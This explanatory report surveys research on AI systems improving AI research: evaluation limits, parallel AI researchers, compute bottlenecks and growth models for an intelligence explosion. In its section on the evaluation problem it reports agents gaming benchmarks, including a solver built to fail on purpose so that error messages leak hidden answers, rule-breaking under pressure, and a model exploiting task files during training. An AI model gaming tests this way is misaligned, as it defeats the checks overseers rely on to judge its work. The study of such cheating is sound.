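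In what they call the ignition test, Srikanth and colleagues tested whether the evolved agent from round 47 was better at proposing rewrites than the engineers' agent. Each agent had three runs of 50 rounds. The evolved agent reached its final level after about 20 rounds and the engineers' agent after about 40, but their average final grades were almost identical, at 0.780 and 0.782. They regard the result as inconclusive because there were so few runs, and more would have cost too much. Both averages are also close to the original run's final grade, so the agents may have been approaching a limit of the underlying model or of the tasks.

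### The evaluation problem

All of these loops keep whatever scores higher, so they can improve an agent only as far as their tests can distinguish better versions from worse ones. The University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) describes this limit as an evaluation ceiling, where an agent's improvement slows or stalls once it has learned everything a fixed test can measure. An agent that solves every task in a benchmark may still have a lot to learn, but the loop can no longer detect further improvement.

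Long before that point, random error starts to distort which versions the loop selects. If each score is true ability plus random error, the highest of a hundred scores probably belongs to a version that was both good and lucky. The Darwin Gödel Machine's results on Polyglot fit this pattern. On the 50 tasks used during the run, the score rose from 14% to 38%. On the full benchmark, the original agent scored about the same as before, but the evolved one scored only 30.7%, so almost a third of the apparent gain disappeared. In AIDE², a lucky version accepted by mistake becomes the basis for all later rewrites.

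A capable agent can also find ways to score well without doing the work. In *The Meta-Agent Challenge*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 12 or 24 hours to build another agent for mathematics, science questions, programming contests, software repair or work in a computer terminal. The builders could test their designs on practice tasks, but the final score came from hidden ones. Only 5 of 39 combinations of model and field beat the human-built baseline on average. Results also varied widely, with one model's three software-repair runs scoring 60%, 51% and 22%. Newer models have since replaced those in the test, so these scores are weak evidence of what the best agents can build now.

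The cheating is of more lasting interest. An auditing program flagged 5 of the 117 runs. *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes one type of attack in which an agent built a solver that failed on purpose so that the error messages would contain the correct answers. Lu and colleagues had kept the hidden tasks on a separate, locked system, and none of the attempts raised a final score. With a weaker barrier, a self-improvement loop would have kept the cheating version as its best and built on it. Agents broke the rules more often under pressure. They did so in seven of eight runs when the researchers withheld the access key that a working solution needed.

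Many tests have weaker barriers. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) examined 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks and found that frontier models could cheat on 323 of them, or 16%. Models also cheat during training. In *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, Adams, Patankar and Martin describe a model that gained 20% on a software benchmark over one weekend while being trained at Poolside, which builds coding models. The model had found a way to exploit the project's later history, which was included in each task's files. NIST, the US standards agency, cites a study in which more capable models generally cheated more often on tasks that they could not solve honestly. If that pattern holds, tests of a self-improving system will become less reliable as it becomes more capable.

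AIDE² provides a counterexample. On tasks that involved speeding up code for graphics processors, the original agent produced code in 55% of cases that was faster in the test but gave no matching benefit in a real program. The final agent did so in 32% of cases, although nothing in the grade rewarded the change. A rate of 32% is still high for a system whose results nobody checks. The final agent had added a standing reminder to its prompts that unseen data would decide the score. When it found a scoring program that crashed whenever a single case failed, it repaired the fault instead of exploiting it.

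### Tests that AI builds and checks

If people had to write and repair every test, their work would limit the speed of the loop. AI can already do part of this work. Zhong and colleagues alternate between a "hacker" that looks for ways to cheat a test and a "fixer" that blocks those cheats, so nobody has to patch each task by hand. The auditor in the Meta-Agent Challenge was a language model, and its verdicts matched a human judge's on all eight runs used to check it. The Cambridge researchers, working with NVIDIA and Flower Labs, have developed a method meant to let agents keep improving beyond the limit of a fixed test. Other researchers develop the evaluators alongside the agents they score, so the test becomes harder as the agents improve.

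These methods are better at preventing cheating on a test than at making the test measure the right thing. A benchmark that nobody can cheat on may still reward skills that matter little for research. If the same model writes the solutions and the tests, it may overlook the same mistake in both. An AI researcher named Yang told Der Spiegel (2026) that people still decide which part of the code AI should improve, and that a system unable to judge its own work might stop after the first loop.

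AI research is better suited to automated improvement than most fields because developers can measure some of its goals directly, such as how long a model takes to train, how much computing power it uses, and how well it predicts new text. These measures leave room for improvement long after a system has solved every task in a benchmark, and they are hard to fake if the system cannot tamper with the measuring equipment. However, a five-minute run only shows whether a change helps a small model, and some changes that help a small model do nothing for a large one. To find out, the developer has to train a larger model, which takes days or weeks.

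## How much do many AI researchers working in parallel speed up research?

A developer with an AI system that can do research can run many copies of it. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year as hardware and algorithms improve. After five years at that rate, the same budget would run about a thousand times as many copies, or fewer if each copy of a newer model needs more computing power. No company could hire people that quickly. But a thousand times as many researchers would produce much less than a thousand times as much research, and how much less affects whether AI could go from AGI to superintelligence in months.

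### More copies and faster copies

A developer can add AI labour by running more copies or by making each copy think faster. In *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), by the research group Forethought, five researchers from leading AI companies considered a scenario in which 30 copies replace each employee and each copy thinks 30 times as fast as a person. Forethought counts this as 900 times the labour.

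Making an AI researcher think 30 times as fast helps research more than running 30 copies of it. Thirty copies can pursue 30 ideas at once, but they are little help with a problem in which each step depends on the one before. A single copy that thinks 30 times as fast gets through a month of such reasoning in a day. Neither more copies nor faster thinking makes an experiment run faster, though a fast copy could do 30 weeks' worth of thinking during a week-long training run.

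### Why doubling the researchers does not double the research

A factory can double its output by doubling its workers, machines and materials and doing everything twice. Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that research doesn't work this way, because making the same discovery a second time is worth almost nothing. Extra researchers help only if they do different useful things and someone can combine the results.

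Duplication can be hard to avoid. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes two coding agents that could read each other's notes and finished work. Within 13 minutes they had each built the same two features from equivalent starting points, and the repeated work didn't improve the best score. One agent had written down that it was going to build one of the features, but the other would have known only if it had reread the right note.

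Preventing this takes communication, which uses up working time. And some steps have to happen in order however many researchers there are, since nobody can analyse an experiment before it finishes. Economists often combine these losses in a single exponent, λ:

*R* = *L*^λ

where *L* is the amount of research labour and *R* is the research output, both measured relative to their starting levels. If λ is 1, doubling the labour doubles the output. If λ is 0.5, doubling the labour raises output by only 41%, and 1,000 times the labour yields about 32 times the output. Getting 1,000 times the output would take a million times the labour. The result is sensitive to λ: the same thousandfold increase yields 16 times the output at 0.4 and 126 times at 0.7.

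The exponent also implies that running copies faster speeds up research more than adding copies does. At λ = 0.5, 900 copies working at human speed would do 30 times as much research as one. Thirty copies working 30 times as fast would do about 164 times as much, if they never had to wait for an experiment.

A constant λ cannot hold for teams of every size, because it implies that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. Trammell's counterexample is a robot factory trying to double its productivity. No number of engineers could do this in ten minutes, because they need several rounds of designing, building and testing. Better tools can raise the limit on speed. For example, an accurate simulator of the production line would let engineers test many changes at once. Trammell calls such tools "parallelization technology", and counts software that coordinates teams of AI agents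 among them.

AI researchers have an advantage over people here because new copies start with the same knowledge and can share code and experiment logs without months of training. But they also have the same biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Developers could eventually train copies to think differently from each other, perhaps more differently than people do, but today's copies are much more alike than the members of a human team.

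### Research also needs experiments

If a developer has a fixed number of chips, running more copies of an AI researcher leaves less experiment compute, the computing power used to test ideas, because the copies run on chips too. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), an economic model of AI research, leaves to future work how a developer would divide its chips among these uses. The researchers Forethought interviewed thought that experiment compute would probably be a bottleneck, but also that AI could learn much more from each experiment.

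How serious a bottleneck this would be depends on how well labour can replace compute. Careful thought can replace some experiments, just as a good mechanic may find a fault without taking the whole engine apart. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If the price of labour rises by 1% relative to the price of compute, and companies respond by using 2% more compute per worker, then σ is 2. A standard formula for the combined research effort is

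*F* = (*γK*ʳ + (1 − *γ*)*L*ʳ)^(1/*r*), with *r* = (σ − 1)/σ

where *K* is experiment compute, *L* is labour and *γ* is the weight on compute. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes *F* = *K*^γ × *L*^(1 − γ), which economists call Cobb-Douglas production. Below 1, the inputs are complements, and a fixed supply of compute puts a ceiling on output however much labour the developer adds. Above 1, they are substitutes, and labour alone can raise output without limit.

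Suppose that labour grows a thousandfold, compute stays fixed, and the two have equal weight. Output then rises as follows:

| Elasticity of substitution | Output with 1,000 times the labour | Output with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (strict complements) | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 32 | no limit |
| 2.58 | about 330 | no limit |

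If labour and compute are strict complements, every experiment needs a fixed amount of labour, so the extra researchers have nothing to do. With Cobb-Douglas production, output rises 32-fold. That matches the earlier figure for λ = 0.5, but here the whole loss comes from holding compute fixed. If a λ of 0.5 for parallel work also applies to the combined effort, the gain falls to less than sixfold.

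### Evidence from AI companies' spending

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. For each, they estimated the number of employees, average wage, chip rental price and research compute. They then checked how much more compute per employee the companies used as compute became cheaper relative to labour.

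The baseline specification uses labour and raw computing power as inputs. It gives an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 2.58, which makes the two strong substitutes. The alternative specification replaces raw computing power with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, and it gives an estimate of −0.10. The elasticity can't be negative in theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would make labour and large experiments strict complements.

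The answers differ because the price of computing power fell while the price of a large experiment rose. As computing became much cheaper relative to wages, companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on it, as they would if it could replace labour. But frontier models grew so quickly that testing at close to their size became more expensive, even on cheaper chips. Companies still spent a growing share on these tests, as they would if nothing could replace them.

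Whitfill and Wu do not settle which specification is right. They note that if raw computing power were the right input, adding the size of frontier models to the calculation should not have changed the answer. However, the data for the specification that includes model size are worse. No company published its research compute for every year, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption implies that the number of large experiments never changed, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong.

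The baseline result also depends on the method and data used. With a different method of calculating compute prices, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which would make labour and compute mild complements. With data from 2020 onwards, it was 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67, so the true value could easily be on either side of 1. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) calls the findings inconclusive and proposes that companies give their teams random amounts of labour and compute and compare their progress. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

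### Whether compute would hold research back only late

Researchers at Epoch AI have argued that limited compute would stop an intelligence explosion early, citing an estimate that the elasticity of substitution (σ) between labour and capital in US factories is about 0.7. Tom Davidson replied in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which he describes as a rough research note. By his calculation, the factory estimate implies that AI software progress could reach only about six times its current speed, even with unlimited superintelligent researchers. Estimates from across the economy imply limits between 2 and 100 times the current speed.

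Davidson doubts that these estimates apply to AI research. They typically come from settings in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, whereas AI labour could grow by many factors of ten. They also measure the effect of more workers, not smarter or faster ones. In a survey he cites, eight AI researchers estimated how fast progress would be if all their colleagues were as good as the best one instead of the median one. Their median guess was six times as fast.

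An AI laboratory has many ways to get more out of the same hardware, whereas a washing-machine factory has few. The laboratory can run smaller experiments and extrapolate from them, design more informative ones, stop unpromising ones early and make its code more efficient. It can also work on improvements that need fewer large training runs, such as better scaffolds. When an algorithm becomes twice as efficient, the laboratory can run twice as many experiments with models of the same ability on the same compute.

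One objection, which underlies Whitfill and Wu's alternative specification, is that the experiments that matter may be those close to the size of the frontier model. A more efficient algorithm doesn't let laboratories run more of these if the frontier model also grows. Davidson answers that algorithms kept improving over the past decade even though the number of such experiments the world could run fell sharply, because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of AI chips. This is good evidence that progress doesn't depend entirely on these experiments. But the number of researchers also rose, which could have partly made up for having fewer experiments. Laboratories also still have to test whether a change that helps a small model helps a large one.

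Davidson also thinks it implausible that unlimited superintelligent labour would speed up progress less than tenfold. He bases this on thinking through what such labour could do and talking to AI researchers, and he accepts that a sceptic could reasonably believe in a lower limit. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* supports his view by arguing that if a company with the same total compute but fewer researchers and less time would make much less progress than today's laboratories, then a company with many fast AI researchers should make much more.

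This comparison is weaker than it looks, because cutting labour can slow progress more than adding labour speeds it up. With an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weights, a company with a thirtieth of the labour would make only 6% as much progress, while one with 30 times the labour would make less than twice as much.

Davidson's best guess is that σ is between about 0.83 and 1. He concludes that limited compute would do little to slow research until AI labour had grown by several factors of ten. The table above suggests that the effect would appear somewhat earlier, since a thousand times the labour raises output 10-fold at the bottom of his range and 32-fold at the top. Still, a tenfold speedup would be enough for a very fast transition if it lasted. Davidson estimates a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could grow 100,000-fold in less than a year without new hardware. At the recent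 rate, that much growth would take about five years.

### How teams of agents scale

Experiments with teams of AI agents give more direct evidence on λ, although most of the teams are small. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter model to work as an organisation. One copy acts as chief executive and hires up to eight other copies as specialists, which share files and a message board. The lines of code that a team wrote grew with the number of specialists to the power 0.41, so doubling the specialists raised output by about a third. The exponent was 0.66 on open-ended tasks, where many approaches could work, and 0.31 on tasks with a fixed specification.

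These exponents are only a rough guide to λ. Lines of code are a poor measure of research, and results from teams of one to eight are weak evidence about teams of thousands. The count also leaves out the chief executive, who does some of the work even in the smallest team. Zarov and colleagues calculate that, because of this omission, the exponent would be about 0.73 even if output were exactly proportional to team size. Some of the shortfall from 1 is real, however, because coordination took 12% of working time with one specialist and 30% with eight. It would have taken much more if every agent had to talk to every other, but the teams developed hierarchies.

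The main benefit of these teams was speed. On a set of difficult mathematical proofs, a team with eight specialists scored 39.0%, compared with 23.8% for a single agent. But teams also do more computing. Across a wider set of tests, a single agent that could write as much text as the whole team recovered about four fifths of the team's gain, but took roughly three times as long. In a transition measured in months, finishing in a third of the time is valuable even if the answers are no better. Teams did not help on the coding benchmarks, which are closer to AI research than most of the other tests.

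Whether a team of agents helps depends on whether the task divides into independent parts. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared 260 combinations of model, task and team structure in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, giving teams and single agents the same amount of computing power. The best teams did 80.8% better than a single agent on financial analysis, while the worst did 70.0% worse on planning tasks in which each step constrains the next. Teams tended to do worse than a single agent once that agent could solve more than about 45% of a task set. If that pattern continues, better models will gain less from teamwork, at least on tasks they already do well.

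AI research contains both kinds of task. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), four agents working in parallel beat a single agent by 21% on an optimisation problem but did no better than one on a task based on Karpathy's autoresearch program. Parallel work helped much more in *ENPIRE* (2026), where agents trained robots and each had its own physical robot for testing ideas. Adding more pairs of agent and robot drastically cut the time needed to find a successful method. The capacity for experiments grew with the number of agents, which would not happen in a laboratory with a fixed supply of chips.

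Similar copies also add less information than their number suggests. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, measure this with a standard statistical correction:

*N*ₑ = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

where *N* is the number of agents, *ρ* is the correlation between their answers and *N*ₑ is the number of fully independent agents that would provide as much information. If *ρ* is 0.5, 30 agents are worth 1.9 independent ones, and no number of agents can be worth more than 2. On hard multiple-choice questions, 30 agents that debated with each other were worth about 1.2. On mathematics problems, they were worth about 6 when they worked separately but only 1.8 when they debated, because they talked each other into agreement. Mixing different models raised the limit, while changing how the agents communicated did not. The tests used mostly small models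 on short questions, so the figures may not apply to frontier agents running their own experiments, but copies of a frontier model also share the same weights.

Better organisation recovers some of the losses. *AReaL-RSI* (2026) gave agents different research roles and had them share results while they sped up code for graphics processors. Their code ran in 1.9–27.5% less time than code from agents that explored independently. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* found that agents stopped making much progress as their sessions grew longer, even when they communicated. Periodically clearing the sessions helped, and on one task it put the team 15% ahead of parallel agents whose sessions weren't cleared. These gains are useful, but a developer with thousands of agents would need far larger ones to bring λ close to 1.

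Evidence on large teams is limited. According to Zarov and colleagues, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 in teams of 1 to 100 agents on day-long tasks and found that scores kept rising with team size, but by less and less. *AIRA_2* (2026), a system for automated AI research, fits its results with a formula that relates performance to the logarithm of the number of agents, so that each doubling eventually adds about the same small amount or less. Its designers decided in advance to use a formula with diminishing returns, so the fit is weak evidence about teams much larger than those they tested.

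OpenAI used about 10,000 agents, the largest team reported so far, to settle the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. This shows that very large teams can produce important research, but not how much the team's size contributed, because OpenAI never tried the problem with a single agent, and human researchers moved agents between problems and passed insights between groups. Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of agents the same AI research problem for a fixed period, to find the point at which extra agents mostly repeat each other's work. Repeating the test with better coordination software would show how quickly developers can move that point.

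## When does the feedback accelerate, and when does it fade?

More researchers make discoveries sooner, but they also use up the easy ones sooner. When AI does the research, each discovery enlarges the workforce. Progress accelerates if the workforce grows fast enough to outweigh the rising difficulty, and fades if it doesn't. Economists compare these two effects with an equation that Charles Jones developed in 1995 to explain growth driven by research.

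### The growth equation

In its simplest form, the equation is

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1 − β) × *E*^λ

where *A* is the quality of AI software and *E* is research effort. As before, λ reflects the losses from working in parallel, while β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. Researchers usually measure *A* by efficiency, so *A* doubles when a system needs half as much computing power to get the same result.

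Dividing both sides by *A* gives the proportional growth rate of software:

*g* = *E*^λ / *A*^β

If β is 0.5 and effort stays constant, software that has become four times as good improves at half its earlier rate. So far, AI companies have avoided such a slowdown by hiring more people and buying more chips.

Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so *E* rises in proportion to *A*. Substituting *A* for *E* gives

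*g* = *A*^λ / *A*^β = *A*^(λ − β)

Progress accelerates if λ > β, because every improvement raises the growth rate. If λ < β, every improvement lowers the growth rate, and progress slows but never stops. Much of the literature states the condition for acceleration as *r* > 1, where *r* = λ/β. This "returns to research effort" is the number of times software quality doubles when the total of all research to date doubles.

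*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* points out that even full automation doesn't guarantee the explosion Good predicted, because returns could diminish too quickly.

### A case on each side of the threshold

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson work through two cases in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). In both, a single AI researcher starts by writing one paper a month, and each paper represents the same amount of research. The first two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can then run two researchers. The researchers don't duplicate each other's work, so λ is 1. Each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last in the fading case, and one and a half times as many in the accelerating case.

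| Doubling | Researchers | Fading: papers | Fading: months | Accelerating: papers | Accelerating: months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| Fourth | 8 | 54 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0.8 |

Research gets harder in both cases. The fading case has a β of about 1.58 and an *r* of 0.63, and the accelerating case has a β of about 0.58 and an *r* of 1.7. Ten doublings, which make the software about a thousand times as efficient, take almost 19 years in the fading case and seven and a half months in the accelerating one.

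In the accelerating case, the doubling times add up to eight months, at which point the equation implies infinitely good software. Real software has physical limits, so *r* must eventually fall. Progress that fades can still be fast at first. Eth and Davidson calculate that if *r* were 0.7 and the first doubling took a month, software would improve about 30-fold in the first year.

### Estimates from past progress

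Because software quality has no natural unit, historical data cannot pin down λ and β separately, but they can give an estimate of the ratio. When software improves at a steady rate while research effort grows, *E*^λ and *A*^β must be growing equally fast. That means λ times the growth rate of effort equals β times the growth rate of software, so

*r* = *g*ₐ / *g*ₑ

where *g*ₐ is the growth rate of software quality and *g*ₑ is the growth rate of research effort.

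For image recognition, Epoch AI compared how fast the computing power needed to train a system to a given accuracy fell with how fast the number of researchers in the field grew. Eth and Davidson combine the resulting estimate with Epoch AI's figures for related fields. They also make a rough estimate for algorithms in general, dividing a median improvement of 28% a year by growth of about 7% a year in US programming jobs and computing degrees. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated *r* for language models in 2025, and Chan and colleagues rely on their work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* mainly uses the cost of running models, which determines how many AI researchers a developer can afford.

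| What improved | Central estimate of *r* | Range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 | Epoch AI |
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 0.5–1.1 | Epoch AI |
| Learning from less data by trial and error | 1.6 | not given | Epoch AI |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 | not given | Epoch AI |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | not given | Epoch AI |
| Algorithms in general | 4 | not given | Eth and Davidson |
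| Language models | 1.9 | 1.1–3.2 | Ho and Whitfill |
| AI efficiency, mainly running costs | 1.1 | 0.5–2.5 | *Efficiency vs Capability* |

Most of the central estimates of *r* are above 1, but most of the ranges include 1. Eth and Davidson first raise the figures, to a best guess of between 1 and 4, because training efficiency leaves out better scaffolds and entirely new abilities, each of which might as much as double *r*. They then lower their guess to between 0.5 and 2, because past progress was helped by rapidly growing computing power, which a software-only explosion would lack. These adjustments are judgements, and they matter more than the differences between most of the measurements. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives about a 50% chance that the software loop could sustain acceleration by itself.

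### When AI does only part of the research

While people still do part of the work, better software may raise research effort less than proportionally. If a 1% improvement in *A* raises effort by φ%, the same substitution gives *r* × φ > 1 as the condition for acceleration. In the simple model, full automation means φ = 1.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates this effect by measuring ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. A 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to a model's score. The paper also assumes that software efficiency and research inputs have both been tripling each year, which makes *r* equal to 1. Acceleration could then sustain itself if each extra point raised research effort by at least 15%.

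The paper's rough estimate of the actual effect is 9% per point. Anthropic's engineers reported that AI had made them four times as productive by spring 2026. Models had gained 16 points since February 2025, when studies showed no clear benefit. A fourfold gain over 16 points compounds at about 9% per point, so the loop had a little over half the strength it needed.

The fourfold figure is probably too high, and research does not speed up as much as engineers do, because it also needs experiments. But each new point probably helps more than earlier ones did, which the average does not show. Chan and colleagues judged in September 2026 that the newest systems were probably approaching the threshold. In a note published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, two of the economists behind the calculation call it "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.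 They are least certain about how more capable models affect the rate of algorithmic progress.

Partial automation could also cause a short burst of growth. Suppose that training a model has two steps, each using half of the computing power, and that AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient. The computing power needed for training falls from 100 units to 50.5, so overall efficiency almost doubles. Progress would then stall until AI could improve the other step too. AI is likely to help most where checking a result takes few resources, as when speeding up code, and less with designing new model architectures.

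*Efficiency vs Capability* separates two conditions that the simple equation combines. AI has to take over the remaining human tasks quickly enough, or people will become the bottleneck. It also has to need less computing power to run, because otherwise a fixed number of chips would spread the same amount of AI labour over more tasks. The paper estimates how quickly AI takes over tasks from METR's measurements of task length, which is the human working time for the longest tasks that models complete with a 50% success rate. If the lengths of research tasks follow the pattern in METR's test set, AI automates about 60% of the remaining human work each time that length doubles.

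By this estimate, the return on taking over tasks is 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22, and the return on efficiency is only 1.07. Both must exceed 1 for the feedback to accelerate, and they did in 49% of 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the published ranges. That figure depends on which ranges the paper selected, so it isn't the probability of an explosion. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations, which is a more robust result. In this model, the feedback can accelerate without complete automation if the human share of research, which never reaches zero, shrinks fast enough.

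### Several sectors together

Improvements in one field also help others. Suppose a 1% improvement in software speeds up software research by 0.8%, and the same is true of chips and chip research. On its own, each loop would fade, because research has to speed up by more than 1% for the growth rate to rise. But if a 1% improvement in each field also speeds up research in the other by 0.3%, improving both by 1% speeds up both kinds of research by 1.1%, and progress accelerates. With more fields, progress accelerates when the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of these effects exceeds 1.

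*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) applies this reasoning to the wider economy. Progress in one field of research helps others, and higher output pays for more research. In a simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating 5% of the work in other sectors produced infinite growth within six years. Tasks that are hard to automate did not change this result if automation advanced quickly enough. Acceleration is easier to reach in this model than in the software equation, but the extra feedback loops depend on slower processes, such as building factories and earning revenue.

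### Falling research productivity

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues showed that research productivity had been falling across many fields. According to Chan and colleagues' summary of the evidence, steady progress in computer hardware, agriculture and drug development has required substantially more researchers. AI research has also used up easy gains, such as removing duplicated text from training data. A sceptic can reasonably ask why AI would be an exception.

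Falling research productivity doesn't have to prevent acceleration, because it means only that β is above zero, and the feedback accelerates if β is below λ. With computer chips, for example, sustaining progress took ever more research, yet Davidson has estimated that the cost of computing power halved about seven times for each doubling of cumulative research spending. For graphics processors from 2006 to 2022, the figure was about five. Both may be overestimates, but they are far above 1. Chip progress still did not explode, because better chips did not supply most of the labour for designing the next ones.

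This reply is weaker if returns diminish faster for AI researchers than for human ones. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes a METR experiment from July 2026 in which agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress levelled off after they had spent a few thousand dollars in a run. Human contributors kept finding improvements, paying roughly $2,500 for each further 1% speedup. The agents' results are weak evidence about AI research in general because they come from a single run and one kind of task. Still, they suggest that historical data on human researchers could overstate *r* for AI.

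### How long acceleration could last

The philosopher David Thorstad objects that an intelligence explosion requires growth to keep accelerating for a long time, which is a strong assumption. Even if *r* is above 1 today, it may not stay above 1 as AI passes human ability.

Eth and Davidson accept that *r* must fall, reaching zero at the physical limits of what fixed hardware can do, but they see no reason to think these limits are just above human level. Humanity still gains from larger populations and greater specialisation, with no sign of a limit. The first AI able to automate research will also probably need orders of magnitude more computation to train than a human brain uses while growing up, which suggests training could become much more efficient.

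These are good reasons to expect further progress but weaker reasons to expect further acceleration, since *r* could fall below 1 long before software reached its limits. But acceleration need not last indefinitely to produce large gains. In the accelerating case in the first table, software improves about 18 times as fast after its efficiency has doubled ten times as it did at the start. If research then became as hard as in the fading case, progress would take about seven more doublings to slow to its original pace. By then the software would be more than 100,000 times as efficient as at the start. Thorstad's objection is strongest if ASI is very far above AGI, but nobody knows how large a gain ASI would require.

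### How much the data can support

The estimates of *r* depend heavily on which growth rates go into them. *Efficiency vs Capability* averages four estimates of efficiency growth to get a gain of about 2.5-fold a year. Dividing each estimate by growth in laboratory staff gives values of *r* from 0.1 to 1.4. The measure of research effort matters too. Staff at leading laboratories grew about 2.4-fold a year, but research and engineering staff across the sector grew by only about 23%. Using the sector-wide figure raises *r* from about 1.1 to more than 4. Counting experiment compute as part of research effort lowers *r* to 0.8.

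The lowest efficiency estimate also exposes a problem with the method. It covers improvements from 2012 to 2023 that made training about 6,930 times as efficient. Apart from a 2.6-fold gain, that improvement came from changes that depend on the scale of training. If researchers need ever larger training runs to benefit from better algorithms, past progress is a poor guide to what AI could achieve on a fixed number of chips.

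*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that developers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected their training runs to grow. If their hardware were fixed, they would have reason to look for methods that suit smaller runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. Nobody has tested how much progress that search would yield.

Better measurements could narrow the range considerably. In the simulations from *Efficiency vs Capability*, acceleration occurred in none of the cases where efficiency growth was in the slowest fifth and in 85% of those where it was in the fastest fifth. Knowing the rate of efficiency growth would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether acceleration occurs. AI companies have much of the necessary data, including how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI researchers,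 but they publish little of it.

### Efficiency and intelligence

The equation treats a better researcher as equivalent to a larger number of ordinary ones. *Efficiency vs Capability* points out that, if so, enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. That is hard to believe. Likewise, running today's AI a thousand times more cheaply would not necessarily produce the ideas of a superintelligence.

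One answer is that developers can turn efficiency into ability by using more efficient training to produce a more capable model with the same computing power. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, a tenfold gain in efficiency is worth about 15 points, almost the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8 in 2026. Eth and Davidson also include new abilities in *A*, counting an improvement as a doubling if it adds as much useful thinking as doubling efficiency would. This makes the equation more relevant to intelligence but harder to test, because nobody has a good way to measure that equivalence.

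*Efficiency vs Capability* avoids part of the problem by tracking the share of tasks AI can do. But if AI became much better than any person at choosing research directions, that would appear in the model only as greater efficiency. The model could therefore underestimate an explosion driven by superhuman research judgement.

Efficiency gains could also accelerate without a similar rise in general ability. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* distinguishes the narrow abilities that help AI find better algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. Only the narrow abilities have to improve for the loop to accelerate. AI might become superhuman at optimising code and proving theorems while improving much more slowly at work with scarce data or slow feedback. That would still accelerate AI research, but it would not produce ASI unless the narrow gains led to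 better general methods, such as a way for models to learn new skills from very few examples.

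## How short could the interval between AGI and ASI be?

When *r* is above 1, each doubling of software quality takes less time than the one before, so progress accelerates. But the length of the transition depends on how long the first doubling takes, how much shorter each later one is, and how many doublings separate AGI from ASI. With the same *r*, the transition could take a few months if the first doubling took a month, or several years if it took a year.

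### From acceleration to a duration

Chan and colleagues calculate a duration for a case in which AI does all AI research. They average Ho and Whitfill's estimates for three fields, which gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. In the growth equation, the speed of progress is proportional to *A*^(λ − β), so each doubling of software quality multiplies the speed by 2^0.39, or about 1.31. The next doubling then takes about 76% as long. If the first doubling takes a time *T*, nine doublings take

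*T* × (1 − 0.763⁹) / (1 − 0.763) ≈ 3.9*T*

They use 4.5 months for *T*, which is how long better software has recently taken to double the efficiency of training. The nine doublings then take about 17 months. By the end, software is 512 times as good as at the start and is improving more than ten times as fast.

The λ of 1.40 is hard to believe. It implies that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, when duplicated work and the need for coordination should keep the gain below twofold. Only the ratio of λ to β can be estimated from past data. If that ratio is right but λ is 0.5, then β is 0.36, and nine doublings take 28 months and make progress only 2.4 times as fast. A tenfold acceleration would take 24 doublings and almost four years. How quickly progress accelerates therefore depends on the difference between λ and β as well as their ratio.

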